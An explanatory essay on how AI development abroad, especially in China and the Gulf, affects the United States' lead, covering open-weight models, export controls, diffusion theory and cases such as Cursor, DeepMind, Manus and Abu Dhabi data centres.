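# How AI development abroad affects a leading country's position

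## What it means for a country to lead in AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing programs, translating documents or looking for flaws in a network. The most capable systems come from companies in the United States and China, and both governments treat a national lead in AI as a matter of wealth and security. The United States currently leads on most measures. But much of the work happens abroad, and it is hard to predict whether a given foreign advance will help or hurt the leading country. A foreign model can make that country richer and safer, make it weaker, or do both, depending on who builds the model and who can use it.

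A valuable American company can be built partly on a Chinese laboratory's work. The makers of Cursor, an American tool that helps programmers write software, built their own coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. Cursor's makers therefore did not have to pay to build a base model from nothing. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 at an implied value of $60 billion. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), working with the House's select committee on China, spent seven months investigating such arrangements and concluded that they endanger the United States. It also found that companies like the Chinese models because they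 are cheap, easy to customise and close to the best, and because no American open-weight model matches them at the price. Cursor told the investigators that it would explore phasing the Chinese models out.

The evidence on safety is just as mixed. The committee's chairmen cite an American developer's finding that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyber exploits (working programs that break into other people's systems) about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, so its finding warrants some caution. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and the chairmen estimate that removing its safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese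 open-source tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The tool was made for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and a bank's own security staff could have run it first.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable when it is released. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers to improve the model's predictions of the next piece of a text. Its developers then train it further on chosen examples and tasks. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others, including several leading Chinese developers, publish them.

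Four inputs matter most. One is compute, meaning the specialised chips, and the data centres that house them, used to train a model and to run it whenever someone asks it a question. The world's AI data centres can draw 29.6 gigawatts of electricity, roughly what New York State needs at peak demand, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), which reports on Stanford University's annual survey of the field.

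Researchers decide what to train and how, and a better method produces a more capable model with the same chips. But researchers are hard to count. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* uses people who publish at NeurIPS, a leading research conference, to represent the field's elite. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 people. This sample presumably misses many engineers at companies that no longer publish how they train their models.

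Developing AI takes money to buy chips and pay researchers. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese AI. Lynch warns that this comparison understates China's spending, because the government also invests through state-backed "guidance funds". Those funds invested an estimated $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, but this covers all industries, so the full amount can't be added to the Chinese AI total.

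AI models learn from data, which includes text and code, examples that paid workers write or label, and increasingly the outputs of other models. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and it passes on some of the older model's ability at lower cost. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that federal investigators caught major Chinese developers harvesting outputs from American frontier models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. It adds that American firms also help supply training data for Chinese models commercially.

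One input can substitute for another to some extent. A clever training method reduces the number of chips a developer needs, and distillation reduces the amount of research. Money can buy chips, but only if the seller's government permits the sale. Because inputs can be substituted in these ways, a country's rank on any single one is a poor guide to how good its models are.

### Absolute and relative gains

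A country makes an absolute gain when it improves on its own earlier position, and a relative gain when it improves compared with a rival. When both countries improve but one improves more, the other makes an absolute gain but a relative loss.

Suppose the leader's overall strength is 100 points and the rival's is 60. The rival releases a new model that businesses in both countries adopt, and the leader gains 10 points from it while the rival gains 15. Both are better off, but the leader's margin has shrunk from 40 points to 35. If the leader's government barred its companies from using the model, the effect would depend on how much of the rival's gain came from selling to those companies.

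| Case | Leader | Rival | Margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 100 | 60 | 40 | 1.67 |
| Both countries use it | 110 | 75 | 35 | 1.47 |
| Leader refuses, rival gains nothing | 100 | 60 | 40 | 1.67 |
| Leader refuses, rival still gains 12 | 100 | 72 | 28 | 1.39 |

A simple formula shows how a government might weigh the two sorts of gain. Let $g_L$ be the leader's gain, $g_R$ the rival's, and $k$ the amount by which the government minds each point that the rival gains over and above its own:

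$$V = g_L - k\,(g_R - g_L)$$

If both countries use the model, its value to the leader is $10 - 5k$. If refusing would leave the rival with nothing, refusing is worth 0, so a government should refuse only if $k$ is above 2. It would then mind each point by which the rival gains more than it does over twice as much as it values a point of its own. If the rival would keep 12 points regardless, refusing is worth $-12k$. That is worse than accepting for any $k$ of zero or more, so even a government that cares a great deal about its margin should use the model. Towards a close ally, $k$ may be near zero, in which case the ally's larger gain is no reason to object.

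An open-weight model looks more like the bottom row of the table. Moonshot would still have Kimi if every American company deleted its copy, though it would lose American customers and some influence. This argument uses made-up numbers, and nobody has measured the real gains on either side. The answer can also depend on how the lead is measured. If the leader gained 10 points and the rival 8, the margin would grow from 40 to 42 while the ratio fell from 1.67 to 1.62.

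The strongest reply to all this is that the leader's 10 points may bring later costs. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites the example of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. The House intelligence committee warned against them in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The Homeland Security committee expects the same with AI, because some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The comparison is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, and the committee itself estimates that replacing one would take months, whereas replacing the telecoms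 equipment took years. But AI models are harder to trace, since developers can adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

### Best model, widest use, control of inputs

People who say a country leads in AI may mean that it has the best model, that its people or products account for the most use, or that it controls something other countries need. These are separate achievements, and at the end of 2026 no country has all three.

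The best model is American, but its lead was only 2.7% in the comparison Lynch gives for March 2026. Having the best model matters most where the second best is not good enough, such as in finding a flaw in a network before an attacker does.

Countries rank very differently by domestic use of AI. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who have used a generative AI product, based on anonymised data from its own software and adjusted for factors such as internet access and device ownership. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranked the United States 21st. By the second quarter, 33.0% of working-age Americans used such products, compared with 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore, according to the Hungarian Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026). An older edition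 put China at 15.4% and the United States at 26.3%, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The Chinese estimate is unreliable because Microsoft has limited data on parts of the country, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes.

These percentages are a limited measure of who leads in AI. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so even at 15.4% it would have more users. According to Világgazdaság, Microsoft itself cautions that a high share of users does not show how much a country profits from the technology. The percentages count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who uses one to design turbines.

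Worldwide use of a country's models is another measure of leadership, and which country leads depends heavily on what one counts. In September 2026, three American chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, received 91% of web visits to AI assistants worldwide, while DeepSeek received 3.4%, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). But on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, Chinese laboratories handled 73% of the traffic in the week to 3 December and American ones 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*.

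Both figures can be right. Web visits leave out phone apps, direct connections between programs, and open-weight models that companies run themselves, so they understate Chinese use. OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Google. They also measure traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and a fixed budget buys more tokens from a cheap model than from an expensive one. Use also varies by region. Microsoft's report on the second half of 2025 found DeepSeek strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and growing fast across Africa with help from partners such as Huawei (Microsoft, 2026).

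A government can use control of inputs against others more directly than any other kind of lead. The United States has more AI data centres than any other country, and it protects its lead with export controls, which the Lowy Institute's *US-China* calls one of its "key tools". These are legal limits on selling chips, equipment or know-how to named countries or buyers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department went further and announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. Yet the chips come largely from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, a dependence that *Stanford Releases AI Index 2026 Highlighting Key Industry Insights* (ypyl, 2026) picks out from the Stanford survey. China also has some control over inputs. If American companies build products on Chinese open-weight models, they will need the next version of those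 models, which Beijing could withhold.

### Four senses of "abroad"

AI work can be foreign to the leading country in several ways, and the weight $k$ in the formula above is different for each.

The clearest case is AI development in a rival state. When Zhipu or Moonshot improves its models, it adds to the resources of the Chinese government, which the United States may one day face in a conflict, and American officials cannot give either company orders. American businesses can still benefit from the improved models, as Cursor did.

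AI work in an ally or close partner mostly adds to the resources the leader can use. American companies get chips from Taiwan in quantities they could not get at home. The main worry is that a blockade or an earthquake on the island would cut off the supply, rather than that Taiwan gains from the work.

The leader's own companies also work overseas. Google owns DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The profits and the models belong to an American company, while Britain gets the salaries and a pool of trained people, and British law applies to the laboratory. Ownership and legal jurisdiction are different kinds of control. The November chip rule deals with a related problem, in which a Chinese customer uses the internet to rent an American chip located in a third country.

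Finally, foreign nationals work inside the leading country. International students earned nearly 60% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded over the past decade, according to NSPC Batten (2026), an American policy centre. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe American strength in AI as "built on Chinese talent". A leading country could lose such talent if foreign nationals go home or if its government stops admitting their successors.

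Real cases often fall under more than one heading. Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese base model, and if the allegations about distillation are true, some Chinese base models got part of their ability from American models.

### From researchers to strategy

The argument about foreign AI and national position starts with people and money, which produce capability. A country leads when it has more capability than others, and the size of its lead affects how much risk developers take and what strategy governments choose.

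None of these links always holds. American private investors outspent Chinese ones 23 to 1 in 2025, yet a few months later the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. Chinese state money and distillation may each explain part of this, and talent surely does. Lynch reports that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers, but the Carnegie Endowment finds more of the NeurIPS researchers it counts as elite working in China. A lead is also relative, so a country can improve its models every month while its lead shrinks. As for risk, a developer with a comfortable lead can spend another two months testing a dangerous model before release, while one whose rival is a few weeks behind may decide that it cannot. But a government could also respond to a narrow lead by seeking an agreement.

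Strategy in turn changes the supply of people and money. The share of top researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in China rose between 2022 and 2025. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment think the likely reasons are China's booming AI industry and tighter American visa rules. If they are right about the visas, a policy that the United States adopted partly for security has helped staff Chinese laboratories.

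## How AI capability becomes national power

A very good model adds nothing to a country's power until somebody uses it, and many things can go wrong before that happens. Soldiers and spies can use it, and businesses can use it to grow, which gives the government more to tax. The government can also withhold the model, or the chips that run it, from countries that need them. If foreigners build their products on the country's tools and formats, the country gains some influence over what they do next.

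### Armies, economies, chokepoints and standards

The quickest military use of AI is probably attacking computer networks. An intelligence agency with a model that finds software flaws needs only a small team, a target and legal permission, so even a short lead may be useful. The advantage disappears if the target fixes the flaw first or if a rival's model finds the same one. The finding about Zhipu's new model suggests a rival can catch up in about five months.

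Most other military uses take much longer. An army that wants AI to plan its supplies must clean up its records, get the model running on classified networks and teach officers when to distrust it. Some scholars still expect AI to narrow the gap between strong and weak armies, because private companies develop it and copying it is fairly cheap. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue the opposite in *Engines of Power* (2021), using the history of electricity in warfare. They think such technologies spread slowly, which favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. But armed forces can fail to do so. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), by the same two scholars, cites a warning that the American military's AI projects were isolated from the best civilian practice. That warning is at least six years old, and the Pentagon may have improved since.

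AI can strengthen a country economically through developers' profits and through the use of models. The profits go to a developer's owners and, through taxes, partly to its home government, while the benefits of use go wherever the users are and are usually far larger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the survey that Lynch summarises, cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 3% of what a major technology is worth to society. It also reports an experiment in which Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. In early 2026 the average user wanted $125, or about $172 billion a year across the country, far more than the tools earned there. The median user wanted $11.40, so a minority of keen users accounts for most of that value.

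Companies have to change how they work before a good model can produce economic growth. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else will probably gain little. Stanford HAI reports that AI raised labour productivity by 4% in a study of 12,000 European firms, but that a survey of 6,000 executives found widespread use and minimal gains. American productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Brynjolfsson thinks this may be the start of a "J-curve", in which companies first bear the cost of adopting a technology and profit from it later, but one good year can have many causes. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI added just 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity growth (the growth that extra workers and machines do not explain) in 2025.

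A government can also use denial to hurt a rival without gaining anything itself. This requires other countries to depend on something the government controls. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how this dependence arises. Global networks tend to develop a few large hubs because each newcomer benefits most from joining where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can then watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. The US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money after the September 11 attacks, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

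AI also has hubs, such as chip production, which American export controls use as a chokepoint. Another is the hosted model, which a company runs on its own servers. An American company that hosts a model can see what a foreign customer asks and can close the account. It could do neither if the customer downloaded an open-weight model and ran it privately. So Chinese developers who publish their weights win many users but gain little of this power over them, apart from control over the next version.

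Using a chokepoint also weakens it, because the targeted countries start to build substitutes. Russia began work on its own bank messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians had talked of cutting it off from SWIFT. Suppose a rival needs four years to make its own chips. Withholding chips weakens it only for those four years, so a government that expects a crisis in year six has acted too early if it withholds them now. This argument for restraint is weaker if the rival would have built the substitute anyway. China was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips in 2022, so the controls probably sped up that work rather than starting it.

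Influence over standards is the hardest of the four to measure. A format becomes a standard when so many people build on it that switching gets expensive, and the country behind it can collect licence fees or shape the rules that products must meet. The American government wants this influence. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a policy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports". But a widely used standard doesn't always keep users with the company that created it. DeepSeek accepts requests in the format that OpenAI devised, so a programmer can move from the American company to the Chinese one by changing a few lines of code.

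### Leading sectors and diffusion

Scholars disagree about which of these steps decides a contest between great powers. The older view, leading-sector theory, holds that a country gains power by inventing a new industry that grows much faster than the rest of the economy, as cotton textiles did in the eighteenth century and chemicals did in the late nineteenth. The country can charge the world high prices for a time, and the profits pay for more research and a stronger military. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who summed this up as a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A government that believes the theory should try to get to the new industry first and stop its secrets from leaking.

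In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University argues that the technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones, such as electricity. These keep improving, have uses in most industries and work best in combination with other inventions. No country can keep such a technology to itself for long, and its benefits arrive slowly. American factories took about four decades after the first dynamos to get a clear boost from electricity. Ding thinks a country rises by spreading the technology through its whole economy, even if somebody else invented it. He thinks this depends mainly on "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools and training systems that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers.

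Jeffrey Ding's evidence comes mostly from three industrial revolutions. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes and criticises this evidence. In the first revolution, Britain's large class of mechanical engineers, many of them taught at night lectures in mechanics' institutes, spread machinery across many trades. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. In the third, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American companies took up computers more widely and the American economy boomed in the 1990s.

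Japan is the most useful of these cases. Wei and Solingen point out in their review that leading-sector theory predicted a change in the leading power, which never came. David Kang, another reviewer, objects that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States however well it used computers. He puts its population at about a third of America's. Ding replies that it was about half, and that Japan's total output reached 71% of the American level, closer than China's 65% today. Ding's argument is stronger on Japan, but Kang's point about China still holds. With four times as many people, China could match America's total output while remaining much poorer per person. Whether that would count as catching up depends on how one measures power, and Ding's measure includes efficiency as well as size.

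Ding also tests his theory statistically on a wider set of countries, to see whether those with better training in software engineering computerised more. The results support the link between skills and adoption, but they provide little evidence for the link between adoption and great-power status, because there have been so few great powers to compare.

### Objections to the diffusion theory

Drezner accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but he objects that nobody can use Ding's theory in time. Governments would have to know in advance which technologies are general-purpose and invest decades before the benefits arrived. Ding answers that there are early signs. One researcher counts how many fields of technology appear among the patents that use a new technology's vocabulary. Ding also cites a study of job advertisements that found machine learning more likely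 to be a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. The objection about delay is harder to answer because, if Ding is right, schools and companies are determining the outcome now, long before any politician could take credit for it.

In testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) said that his argument concerned economic competition and had less bearing on the other ways AI could affect national security. A country could therefore fall behind in spreading AI through its economy and still gain a great deal from being the first to have a model that can break into computer networks.

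The most serious objection is that AI may not behave like electricity. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it could drive its own spread. Unlike a dynamo, an AI model can help develop its successor by writing code and running experiments. An inventor could then use each lead to gain a bigger one. RAND, an American research organisation, describes two views of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Some people expect rivals to invest and imitate until the leader's advantage wears away, as in the past. Others think the leader could entrench itself permanently.

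Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives an economic version of the second view. Suppose that after AGI an economy of size $Y$ grows at a rate

$$g = aY^{\varphi}$$

where $a$ and $\varphi$ are constants. If $\varphi$ is zero, both countries grow at the same rate and the ratio between them never changes. If $\varphi$ is above zero, the larger economy grows faster. With $\varphi = 1$, a leader of size 100 that grows by 5% a year faces a follower of size 60 that grows by only 3%, and the gap between those rates widens every year.

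The essay treats the objection that followers could keep up by copying as fairly convincing. One reply in the comments is that spying, leaks and imitation happen at human speed. If AI let a country make a century's worth of ordinary progress in one year, a rival that needed a year to copy its discoveries would be that far behind.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that research matters so much. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises and disputes their view that research and development has produced only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. They expect AI to raise growth mainly by taking over ordinary jobs throughout the economy, which is much closer to Ding's theory.

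The best Chinese models are close behind the best American one, which suggests that so far countries can keep up by copying the leader. But the leader's advantage would compound only once AI did a large share of the research, so a narrow gap before then doesn't rule out a growing lead afterwards.

### The United States and China in 2025 and 2026

Recent figures allow a rough test of both theories' claims about the present contest. The figures below come from Stanford HAI, except the last row, which repeats the OpenRouter traffic that UA.News reported.

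| Measure | United States | China | Most relevant to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Leading sectors |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | Leading sectors |
| Organisations using AI, 2023 | 61% (North America) | 48% (Greater China) | Diffusion |
| Organisations using AI, 2025 | 90% (North America) | 88% (Greater China) | Diffusion |
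| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 34,200 | 295,000 | Diffusion |
| OpenRouter traffic, week to 3 December 2026 | 19% | 73% | Both |

Leading-sector theory implies that the United States should gain from its AI inventions, but less than Britain did from cotton, because it lacks the near-monopoly on which the theory depends. A company will struggle to charge monopoly prices for a model when customers can download one that is nearly as good. American companies raise far more private money than Chinese ones, though Chinese state funds make up some of the difference. Lynch reports that American companies also still produce more top-tier models and higher-impact patents. China leads in the number of patents and scientific papers.

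The diffusion figures are less clear. Ding's book concluded that the United States was better placed to spread AI through its economy, partly because its businesses were ahead in adopting software. He was still making the case for diffusion in December 2025, on Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). The business survey in the table, by the consultancy McKinsey, suggests that this advantage has been shrinking fast. North America led Greater China by 13 percentage points in 2023 and by only two in 2025.

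That survey is a crude measure, though, because it counts an organisation as a user even if only one department has AI, and it relies on what respondents report about their own employers. Europe ranked first in 2025 with 91%, but few people would say it leads in AI. Deeper use remains rare everywhere. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of companies were using AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) on a large scale. Most of the diffusion that matters in Ding's theory has not yet happened in either country. Individual use was probably still higher in the United States than in China in 2025.

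Robots are the strongest evidence in China's favor. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, up from about 21% in 2013. It installed 8.6 times as many as the United States, where installations fell by 9%. Per person, it installed about twice as many. The official definition of an industrial robot covers any reprogrammable arm that moves in three or more axes, whether or not it uses modern AI. The figures are therefore better evidence that China is good at putting machines into factories than that it has already put AI there. That ability matters a lot in Ding's theory, because the same engineers could later fit better software to the robots.

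The worldwide use of Chinese open-weight models fits neither theory neatly. Under leading-sector theory, China is giving away the profits of a new industry, though doing so also takes profits from American companies. Ding's theory is about adoption at home, so it implies that the gains go to whichever country uses the models well. When Cursor's makers built a coding tool on Kimi, they helped spread AI through the American economy. Such use mostly gives China influence over standards and a chance to sell related services, and nobody has a good estimate of what either is worth.

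The two governments don't follow one theory each. China, for example, is pursuing both widespread adoption and AGI. Its "AI Plus" plan aims for 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the newsletter essay *The AGI Windfall Mirage*. The essay goes too far in taking this as proof that China is racing for diffusion alone. China's 2026 Five-Year Plan treats AGI as a separate goal from general-purpose large models, as ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out, and more Chinese scientists now see self-improving AI as a promising way to reach it.

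American policy leans towards the leading-sector view, and Ding thinks this is a mistake. In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, he criticizes policymakers for fixating on stopping advanced inventions from leaking to China. He singles out turning away Chinese students as self-destructive, because those students add to the broad supply of engineers that the United States needs to use AI well.

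## What depends on where people, companies, computers and models are

The people, company and computers behind one AI system are often in different countries. Researchers in London may work for a company registered in the United States, which may run their model in a data centre near Abu Dhabi. Each government can act directly on whatever is in its own territory, but has to ask, pay or threaten others to get anything outside it. A leading country can therefore lose one kind of control over a model and keep the others.

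### What each location allows a government to do

The table assumes a government that is willing to use its powers and has passed the laws it needs. In practice, the limits on governments vary a lot. A British minister needs a statute and can lose in court, while Chinese officials face much weaker checks.

| What is in the country | What the host state can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Tax their pay, question them, stop them from leaving, draft them into military work | Get the model itself if the employer keeps it elsewhere, or make people forget what they know once they have left |
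| The company's registration | Tax its profits, demand its records, block its sale, restrict its exports, order it to supply the military | Easily reach staff or machines in a country whose government objects |
| A data centre | Tax and inspect it, cut its power, seize the machines, reserve capacity for its military | Make replacement chips, or keep the machines running well for long without the supplier's parts and software |
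| Private weights | Order the operator to hand over a copy, seize one, forbid their export, give its military access | Recall copies stored abroad, or train the next version without the people who made this one |
| Published weights | Use them for any purpose, including war, and stop its own companies from publishing later versions | Withdraw copies that others have downloaded, or tax and watch the people who use them |

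A state can also exercise power abroad through companies subject to its laws. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company stores in a foreign data centre. American export law also continues to apply to chips after they are sold abroad, so Washington can set conditions on how a foreign owner uses a chip years after buying it.

Seizure is the most drastic of these powers, and a government can probably use it only once. It would gain the building and its computers, but few foreign companies would build in that country again.

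### DeepMind and Microsoft Research Asia

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with its own American AI team in 2023. Britain still has authority over the laboratory's staff in the country and their work there. It taxes their salaries, and in 2017 its data protection regulator ruled that a London hospital trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. British law also affects which companies can hire the researchers, because British courts enforce reasonable agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor. California refuses to enforce most such agreements. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had used them to keep some departing staff from joining competitors for up to a year.

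Google's purchase of DeepMind gave the United States power over the company. The United States taxes Google's profits and can restrict its exports, and in 2025 the Pentagon gave Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million. DeepMind's founders had reportedly made Google promise to keep their technology from military use. Google dropped its general pledge against building AI for weapons in February 2025, and Britain had no say in that decision. Britain could probably block a similar sale today, because the National Security and Investment Act has let ministers stop purchases of AI companies since January 2022. The law doesn't cover the DeepMind sale, because it applies only to deals completed from 12 November 2020. Britain may not have lost by the sale, since Google paid for chips and research that an independent DeepMind might never have been able to afford.

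Microsoft opened its Beijing laboratory, now called Microsoft Research Asia, in 1998. Four researchers there, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, wrote *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), usually known as the ResNet paper. At the time, adding more layers to an already deep neural network often made it worse, even on the examples it was training on. The four researchers had each block of layers learn only a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$, so that the block's output was

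$$y = F(x) + x$$

A block with nothing useful to add can then pass its input along almost unchanged by keeping $F(x)$ close to zero. They trained a 152-layer network this way, and today's large language models use the same shortcut.

The United States had power over Microsoft, which owned the lab, but "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" made the team's method public, so neither the American nor the Chinese government could keep it from the other. Where the four researchers went next mattered more. Kaiming He moved to Facebook in California. Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang went to Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company that the United States put on its export blacklist in 2019, and Shaoqing Ren co-founded a Chinese self-driving company. China gained the experience of three of the four, much of which Microsoft had paid for.

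Microsoft has since limited what China can gain from the laboratory. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that the company had restricted the laboratory's work on subjects such as facial recognition and excluded its researchers from the teams with early access to OpenAI's GPT-4. A company can restrict a laboratory it owns in any country. If it keeps its best model weights out of that country, the government cannot seize them there, but the laboratory's staff may also learn less and leave sooner.

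### Manus

The sale of Manus tested whether a company can escape a government's control by moving to another country. Manus is an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports on its own. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese-founded company with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Butterfly Effect launched Manus in March 2025, then turned Manus into a Singapore company that summer and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought Manus on 29 December.

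By then Manus was a Singaporean company, and its buyer, Meta, was American. But in March 2026 China barred two of Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, as The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports. On 27 April China's top planning agency prohibited the purchase and told all parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

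The law firm O'Melveny points out that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any legal entity, and takes this as a sign that Beijing was looking past the company's registration to the Chinese business behind it. Zhou (2026) notes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the order was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector under investment rules that took effect in 2021.

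By June Meta had given way and cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). In August Manus told its users that it would delete some of the data they had created since the purchase and return to operating as an independent company, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

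The company was registered in Singapore, but that did not save the sale. The founders were within China's reach, which probably mattered most. Meta also had a commercial reason to obey, because it sold about $18 billion of advertising to customers in China in 2024. The United States gained very little beyond whatever Meta's engineers learned about the product in about five months. But blocking the sale may also hurt China, because a Chinese founder who hopes to sell to an American company now has a reason to leave before building anything.

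### Building data centres in the Gulf

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would draw five gigawatts of power, about a sixth of what all the world's AI data centres can draw now. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt of capacity, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate.

Supporters of such projects point first to electricity. A new data centre in the United States can wait years for a grid connection, whereas the UAE has gas, sunshine and a government that can approve a power station quickly. The Gulf states also have money to invest, and the UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Supporters also cite the alliance. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran in the war that began in February 2026, and American officials treated access to chips partly as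 a reward, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Finally, supporters argue that a Gulf state turned away by Washington could buy Chinese chips instead, though this argument is weaker while Chinese manufacturers struggle to make enough for China.

Theft of model weights is one of the main worries. To run a model from Abu Dhabi, a company has to keep a copy of the weights there. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Encryption and guards help, but the host's intelligence service has years to recruit an insider.

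Chips can also end up with the wrong user. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that smuggling was easy to detect because the servers are enormous and an inspector can count them. He was right about the largest installations, but a count misses Chinese customers who rent the chips remotely.

The host country also gains leverage, because it controls the permits and the electricity. The leader can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, so each side has something to lose, but a dispute over oil or a war could still put the data centre at risk. Distance from home adds a physical danger, because a missile aimed at something else could hit the data centre. The UAE intercepted hundreds of missiles in this year's war.

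In the Gulf case, the UAE gets the power to inspect the buildings, tax them and shut them down. The United States keeps its authority over OpenAI and Oracle and over the supply of chips. It may soon gain more authority, because G42, which the Emirati national security adviser Sheikh Tahnoon controls, plans to become an American company with mostly American investors. The United States would then have the powers a country has over companies registered there, although the machines would remain in Abu Dhabi.

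Critics doubt that national interest fully explains the arrangement. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that MGX, an Emirati investment firm, later used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded testimony about the chip rule that favours MGX. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

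### American chip rules for allies and partners

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a single worldwide system that sorted countries into tiers and required licences for exporting some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and has since dealt with countries separately. In January 2026, it also changed how it reviews licence applications for some chip sales to China.

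On 14 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, moved the UAE into the group of countries that gets the most favourable treatment. The department's stated reasons included the UAE's help against Iran and its trade and investment, according to Freifeld (2026) in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The rule widens the exceptions to licensing, but the bureau must approve recipients by name, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. Some press reports wrongly suggested that Emiratis could now buy whatever they liked.

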